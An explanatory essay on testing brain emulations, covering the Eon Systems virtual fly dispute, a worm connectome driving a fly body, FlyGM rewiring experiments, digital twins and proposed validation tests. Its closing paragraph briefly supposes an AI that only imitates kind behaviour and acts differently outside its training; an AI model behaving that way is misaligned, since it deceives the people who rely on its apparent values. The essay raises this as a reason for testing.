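Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of a chip and still learned little about how it works. They were trying to explain the chip, so their result may not count against using experiments to shrink a brain simulation. Shrinking a simulation is easier, because a modeller can measure the error after each cut without explaining how the brain works. The result may still not explain the brain, since a core of ten billion neurons could need less computing power than a whole brain and be just as hard to understand.

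Experiments on an emulation can show only that something it includes is unnecessary. If the modeller left out astrocytes, no experiment on the emulation will show that the brain needs them. The first version therefore has to include nearly everything that might matter, which means it also requires the most measurement and computation.

The program also has to work for the right reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed activity often fail to determine a model's settings, and they call for experiments that disturb chosen neurons. Fournier and colleagues' 100 circuits all produced a normal rhythm but differed in how well they withstood the same changes. A modeller who had only one of these circuits, and knew only its normal rhythm, might identify the core of that model rather than the core of the lobster's own circuit. To guard against this, experimenters would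 have to repeat a sample of the removals in living animals and check that the program fails when the animals do.

The modeller also has to decide whether to readjust the remaining parts after each removal. Testing without readjustment shows which parts this particular brain needs as it is, which is more useful for preserving a person. If the modeller does readjust them, they may find a smaller set of parts that can do the same work with different settings. That is more useful for building AGI, which doesn't need to keep any particular brain's settings.

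Anyone with an accurate and complete emulation of a human brain would already have AGI, so finding the core would make it cheaper and perhaps easier to understand, but would not help create it. The method could help earlier only if it worked on partial models or on smaller animals. If a fly emulation kept its behaviour without a certain kind of molecular detail, researchers modelling a mouse brain would have a reason to try leaving that detail out, and they could check the result against recordings from mice.

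## How to tell a faithful copy from an imitation

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on a person's diary. It can pass for the writer until someone asks about a memory that the diary omits. A person who wrote 500 words a day for 50 years would produce about 9 million words, or roughly 55 megabytes of text. Storing the connections of a human brain takes about 1.2 petabytes, roughly 20 million times as much, so a huge number of different brains could have produced the same diary.

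To catch the imitation, a tester needs to ask a question that the diary doesn't answer and check the reply against another source, such as the writer's sister. Testers of brain models face the same problem. If modellers have built a behaviour into a model, or trained the model to produce it, the behaviour is weak evidence that the model works as the brain does. In 2026 this problem led to a public dispute over a virtual fly.

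### The Eon Systems fly

In early March 2026, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video of a simulated fly walking around a sandpit in search of banana. The fly stops to clean its antennae, then reaches the food and eats, while dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

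Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) then explained how the fly works. The company's engineers had combined models that other researchers had published. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' network of identical point neurons, and Lappalainen and colleagues' network supplies the vision. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and a shape copied from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

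The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae. The program runs the brain for one interval and reads the activity of a few neurons that the engineers chose by hand. oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, starts feeding. The program then runs the body for the same length of time, which changes what the fly senses next.

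A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. There, about 15,000 neurons turn the signals into leg movements. Eon's simulated fly has no nerve cord. Separate programs, which engineers trained to imitate how real flies walk, control its legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The engineers also chose how strongly each neuron affects the body, somewhat arbitrarily by their own account. The visual network sends its activity to the brain model, but the company calls this input "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

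*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, objects in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body already able to balance and walk can turn almost any signal, even random noise, into plausible steps. A viewer therefore can't tell whether the brain model is working or the body is correcting its mistakes.

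The objection about noise applies better to walking than to feeding. In Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test, sugar almost never made MN9 fire, so a fly with a shuffled brain would probably not eat even when it touched the banana. The connectome therefore contributes to feeding in Eon's fly by linking the taste of sugar to the right motor neuron. But the three-rule script makes the same link, so the video provides almost no evidence about the rest of the brain.

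The 91 per cent accuracy that some descriptions attribute to the virtual fly most likely comes from Shiu and colleagues' 2024 paper, where it is the share of checkable predictions that agreed with experiments. Those predictions were mostly about which neurons would respond, or would affect feeding or grooming, in a brain model without a body. The figure does not measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a living fly's. Eon's technical account includes neither the figure nor any measurement of that match.

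Andregg defended the word "upload" by telling The Verge that uploading has different levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, by this standard, the two published brain models were partial uploads before Eon used them. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, led the work on one of those models and co-wrote the 2025 report. He was later more cautious than Andregg, agreeing in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and suggesting the terms digital twin or embodied model. Eon's technical account had already listed hunger, hormones and learning among the things largely missing from the fly.

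### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, biologists at the University of Washington released a virtual fly with a simulated worm's brain. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connects a simulation of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a model of a fly's body. The body's 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and how fast they are changing. The program mixes these signals at random and sends them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, including some that detect smells in a living worm. The strengths of the connections between the worm's neurons come from its connectome and never change.

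An artificial neural network, the decoder, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. The researchers trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. They rewarded it when the legs moved like a real fly's. The finished model walks realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

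The decoder can do this because walking repeats. The leg sensors report where each leg is in its cycle, and as these signals pass through the worm's neurons they come out as rhythms with different timings. Suppose that one motor neuron follows sin(ωt) and another follows cos(ωt), where ω sets the pace of the steps. The decoder can combine them into a rhythm with any delay φ (phi):

sin(ωt − φ) = cos φ × sin(ωt) − sin φ × cos(ωt)

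To move a joint one third of a cycle (120 degrees) later than the first neuron, the decoder multiplies the first neuron's signal by −0.5 and the second's by −0.87, then adds the results. If every joint moved in a simple wave, these two neurons could drive all 42 actuators. Real joint movements are more complicated, but a trained network can learn them too. The worm's wiring only has to pass on the rhythm without destroying it.

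Brunton and her colleagues concluded that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they did not test this. In eLife's public reviews of *The digital sphinx*, one of the three reviewers asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled one or some other simple system. Another noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring may be well suited to producing rhythms. If so, the walking would depend partly on the worm's biology, though not on the fly's.

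The third reviewer suspected that the trick would be harder to repeat for behaviours without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight. A fly's internal compass has to keep track of direction in the dark. A decoder that responds only to present activity has no memory, so the network feeding into it would have to store the direction. Realistic walking is therefore an especially easy test to pass with the wrong brain. The reviewer also asked how the researchers would have known that their model was meaningless if they had used a fly's connectome and connected the sensors correctly.

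### Rewiring the fly

One test is to change the wiring, retrain the model and see whether it gets worse. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* with FlyGM, a controller based on the connectome of a fly's brain. A trained encoder compresses 1,253 measurements from the virtual body and its eyes into 32 numbers and passes them to the sensory neurons. Signals then spread through the network in proportion to the number of synapses between neurons. A trained decoder turns the activity of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body.

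FlyGM also has trainable numbers for each neuron, which stand in for properties that a connectome doesn't show, such as how excitable the cell is. Jin and colleagues first trained it to imitate a conventional artificial network that could already walk, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to a rewired version, in which every neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners. They also trained a network with completely random connections and a conventional network with more trainable numbers than FlyGM.

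The table gives the average error in the direction of the body, in degrees, for a fly walking at 3 centimetres a second. In the sharp turn, the fly has to rotate at 7 radians a second, slightly more than one full circle per second.

| Network | Connection strengths | Walking straight | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | From synapse counts | 5.57 | 8.29 |
| Fly connectome | All equal | 5.90 | 11.00 |
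| Rewired connectome | All equal | 7.77 | 13.55 |
| Random connections | All equal | 11.33 | 125.36 |
| Conventional network | Learned in training | 7.18 | 13.90 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the first row and the others, but the rewired and random networks did not have the advantage of connection strengths based on synapse counts. It is fairer to compare those networks with the second row. On that comparison, the real wiring reduces the error in the sharp turn by about 2.6 degrees instead of 5.3. This is still much larger than the variation between runs, so the fly's wiring seems to help a controller learn to walk.

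The trained numbers for each neuron help about as much as the wiring. When Jin and colleagues removed them from the network with equal connection strengths, its error in the sharp turn rose from 11.00 to 13.23, almost as high as the rewired network's. FlyGM is therefore partly a copy of the fly and partly a product of training.

The neurons in FlyGM also don't work like a fly's neurons. Each one's state is a list of 32 numbers with no direct biological meaning, and the model treats the neurotransmitter glutamate as excitatory, although it often inhibits neurons in flies. Different classes of neuron in FlyGM show different patterns of activity, which did not happen in the random network. But Jin and colleagues did not compare the activity of individual neurons with recordings from walking flies. Their results support using the connectome as a starting point for a controller, but they don't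 show that the controller produces walking in the same way as a fly's brain.

### Models fitted to recordings

Some researchers leave out the wiring and train a model directly on recordings of brain activity. They often call the result a digital twin. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a twin of the part of a mouse's brain that processes vision. *Building AI simulations of the human brain* (Weiler) reports that Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford University trained it on activity from mice watching action films, and that it can predict how the neurons would respond to new images.

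Predicting responses to new images is a much better test than reproducing the recordings used in training, but the model may still have the causes wrong. Suppose neuron C excites both A and B, which are not connected to each other. A and B will always fire together, so a model trained on recordings of A and B alone can predict B from A almost perfectly. If an experimenter silences A, the model will predict that B falls silent too, but the real B will keep firing. More recordings of the undisturbed brain would not correct the mistake, because A and B would fire together in all of them.

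Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, argues that a model trained only on neural activity and behaviour could eventually become indistinguishable from the animal, even in its conscious states. He expects accuracy to improve with more data and finer recordings, without anyone having to know the mechanism. He calls such models emulators because he thinks they would implicitly learn cause and effect in the brain. Surgeons can produce experiences, and even an urge to move, by electrically stimulating the brain, and he infers from this that it doesn't matter how a brain reaches a given state.

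The surgical evidence is weaker than Mitelut suggests, because the surgeon stimulates an otherwise intact brain. Stimulation shows that an outside signal can replace one of the usual causes of an experience, but not that a program can replace the brain. It would be more useful to him as a source of training data. If experimenters silenced A in some recordings and C in others, a program could learn that A doesn't drive B.

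Mitelut calculates that recording 128 signals a thousand times a second from 15 rodents for two years would produce about 100 trillion measurements, similar to his estimate of the amount of text used to train the language model GPT-4. But a mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, so each signal would combine the activity of roughly half a million of them. Many measurements would also be nearly the same as those a millisecond earlier. The data set could therefore be very large and still leave most of the brain's state undetermined.

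This problem is harder to avoid in people, because researchers can rarely put electrodes in their brains. On 2 November 2026, Stanford announced a plan to build a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team aims to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each.

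Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says the team will test the model on conditions left out of its training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. The team will use two kinds of scanner. One follows blood flow and oxygen across the brain at a resolution of about a millimetre. The other detects the magnetic fields of active neurons to the millisecond but locates them less precisely. In the first experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. They will have the two kinds of scan at different times.

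A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, and a scanner can't separate them. If two neurons together fire 20 times a second, each may be firing 10 times, or one may be firing all 20. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hypothesises that a model that has to match both kinds of scan, as well as behaviour, will reveal finer detail than either scanner can, rivalling recordings from inside the brain. The team could test this by using the model to predict the activity of neurons in patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, provided that none of those recordings were used to build the model.

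Even if the prediction failed, the model could be useful for the project's stated purposes, which are to understand the brain and improve treatment, not to copy a person. Other human twins are much coarser. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people, each with only 90 brain regions, or nearly a billion neurons per region. Models fitted to individuals matched brain scans an average of 12 per cent better than group models did. This shows that the scans contain information about individual differences, but these twins contain nothing that could hold a person's memories or do a person's job.

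### Tests for a serious claim

Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain emulation has no standard criteria for success. They call for testing an emulation's behaviour and its responses to controlled disturbances, as well as its predictions of neural activity. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they represent connections well, but that their builders have done little to check how the simulations behave.

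A modeller who claims that the wiring matters should first compare the model with a simple script and with a version whose wiring has been shuffled, given the same training. If the model does better than both, the wiring contributes something, as it does in FlyGM, but an inaccurate copy of the brain could also pass this test.

The next step is to compare the model's activity with recordings that were not used to build it. These should include other neurons and other situations, because the next second of the same recording may be easy to predict. No model can predict a noisy neuron perfectly. If a neuron's responses to the same stimulus on two occasions have a correlation of 0.64, even a perfect prediction of its average response would have a correlation of only about 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with either one. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore a good result for this neuron, but would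 be less good for a more reliable one.

The Carboncopies Foundation considers it essential to compare an emulation's internal activity with the brain's, because the two should match and completing a task isn't enough. It suggests checking whether a virtual fly has the same internal compass as a real one. The digital sphinx would fail this test immediately, since nobody could say which of its 302 neurons should correspond to the compass.

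A model can match the brain's activity and still have the wrong causes, as the example of A, B and C shows, so experimenters need to silence or activate neurons in the animal and make the same changes in the model. They should choose neurons whose effects the modeller did not build in. Activating DNa02 on one side will make Eon's fly turn, but only because the engineers connected that neuron to the steering. A more informative test would be to silence a neuron several steps earlier and see whether the virtual fly and a living one change course in the same way.

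Unfamiliar situations can expose a model that has only learned a list of responses. In Eon's video the fly meets dust and food one after the other, so there may be only one sensible response at each moment. An experimenter could present both at once, or compare a hungry fly with one that has just eaten. Eon's fly would probably respond to sugar the same way both times, because its brain has no hunger. Living flies change how they walk after losing a leg. If a virtual fly did the same, the experimenter would have to find out whether the brain model or the walking program had caused the change.

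The last test, which takes the most time, is whether the copy learns and forgets as the living animal does. A living fly given repeated electric shocks along with a particular smell learns to avoid the smell, and can remember to do so for hours or days. Eon's fly can't learn this, because its synapses never change. A copy that did learn it should also forget it at about the normal rate, and the learning should not disrupt older behaviour such as feeding. Modellers could run this test on a copy of a fly long before they could run a similar one on a copy of a person.

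### Which tests matter for AGI

For AGI, the most important tests are performance in unfamiliar situations and learning over time. If a system passes them on a wide range of intellectual tasks, it is AGI even if its internal activity looks nothing like a brain's. The objection that Eon's fly could be a script is also less serious for AGI than for uploading. A script that could do most of a person's intellectual work would have to be far more complex than one that imitates a fly, but it would be what the engineer wanted.

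Copying an individual requires stricter tests. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes scanning, which captures one brain's state, from learning the rules by which neurons work and change. A generic copy needs accurate rules but could combine scans of several people, if the combination still worked. A copy of an individual also needs an accurate scan, and testers would have to check it against memories the person had never written down. An AGI with invented childhood memories would be a poor copy of any individual, though it might still be good at engineering.

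Tests of internal activity matter to people who hope to reach AGI by copying a brain. They can't give a fly or a mouse an intellectual task, so they need other evidence that their methods work before spending billions on a human brain. If a mouse model predicts new recordings and responds correctly when experimenters silence some of its neurons, the same methods are more likely to work on a human. A model that only moves a virtual mouse convincingly is weaker evidence, because its builders may have trained a good decoder and learned little about copying brains.

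Shuffling the wiring would also show whether copying it was worth the effort. Suppose engineers trained a network based on a human connectome until it could do most intellectual jobs, and a shuffled version did equally well after the same training. The engineers would have built AGI, but they could have done so without mapping the connectome.

Some people want to copy the brain partly because they hope an AI built like a human would be easier to align with human values, a motive Zanichelli and colleagues mention. People with this motive have a stronger reason to test what happens inside the copy, because an AI that had only learned to imitate kind behaviour might behave quite differently in situations unlike its training.
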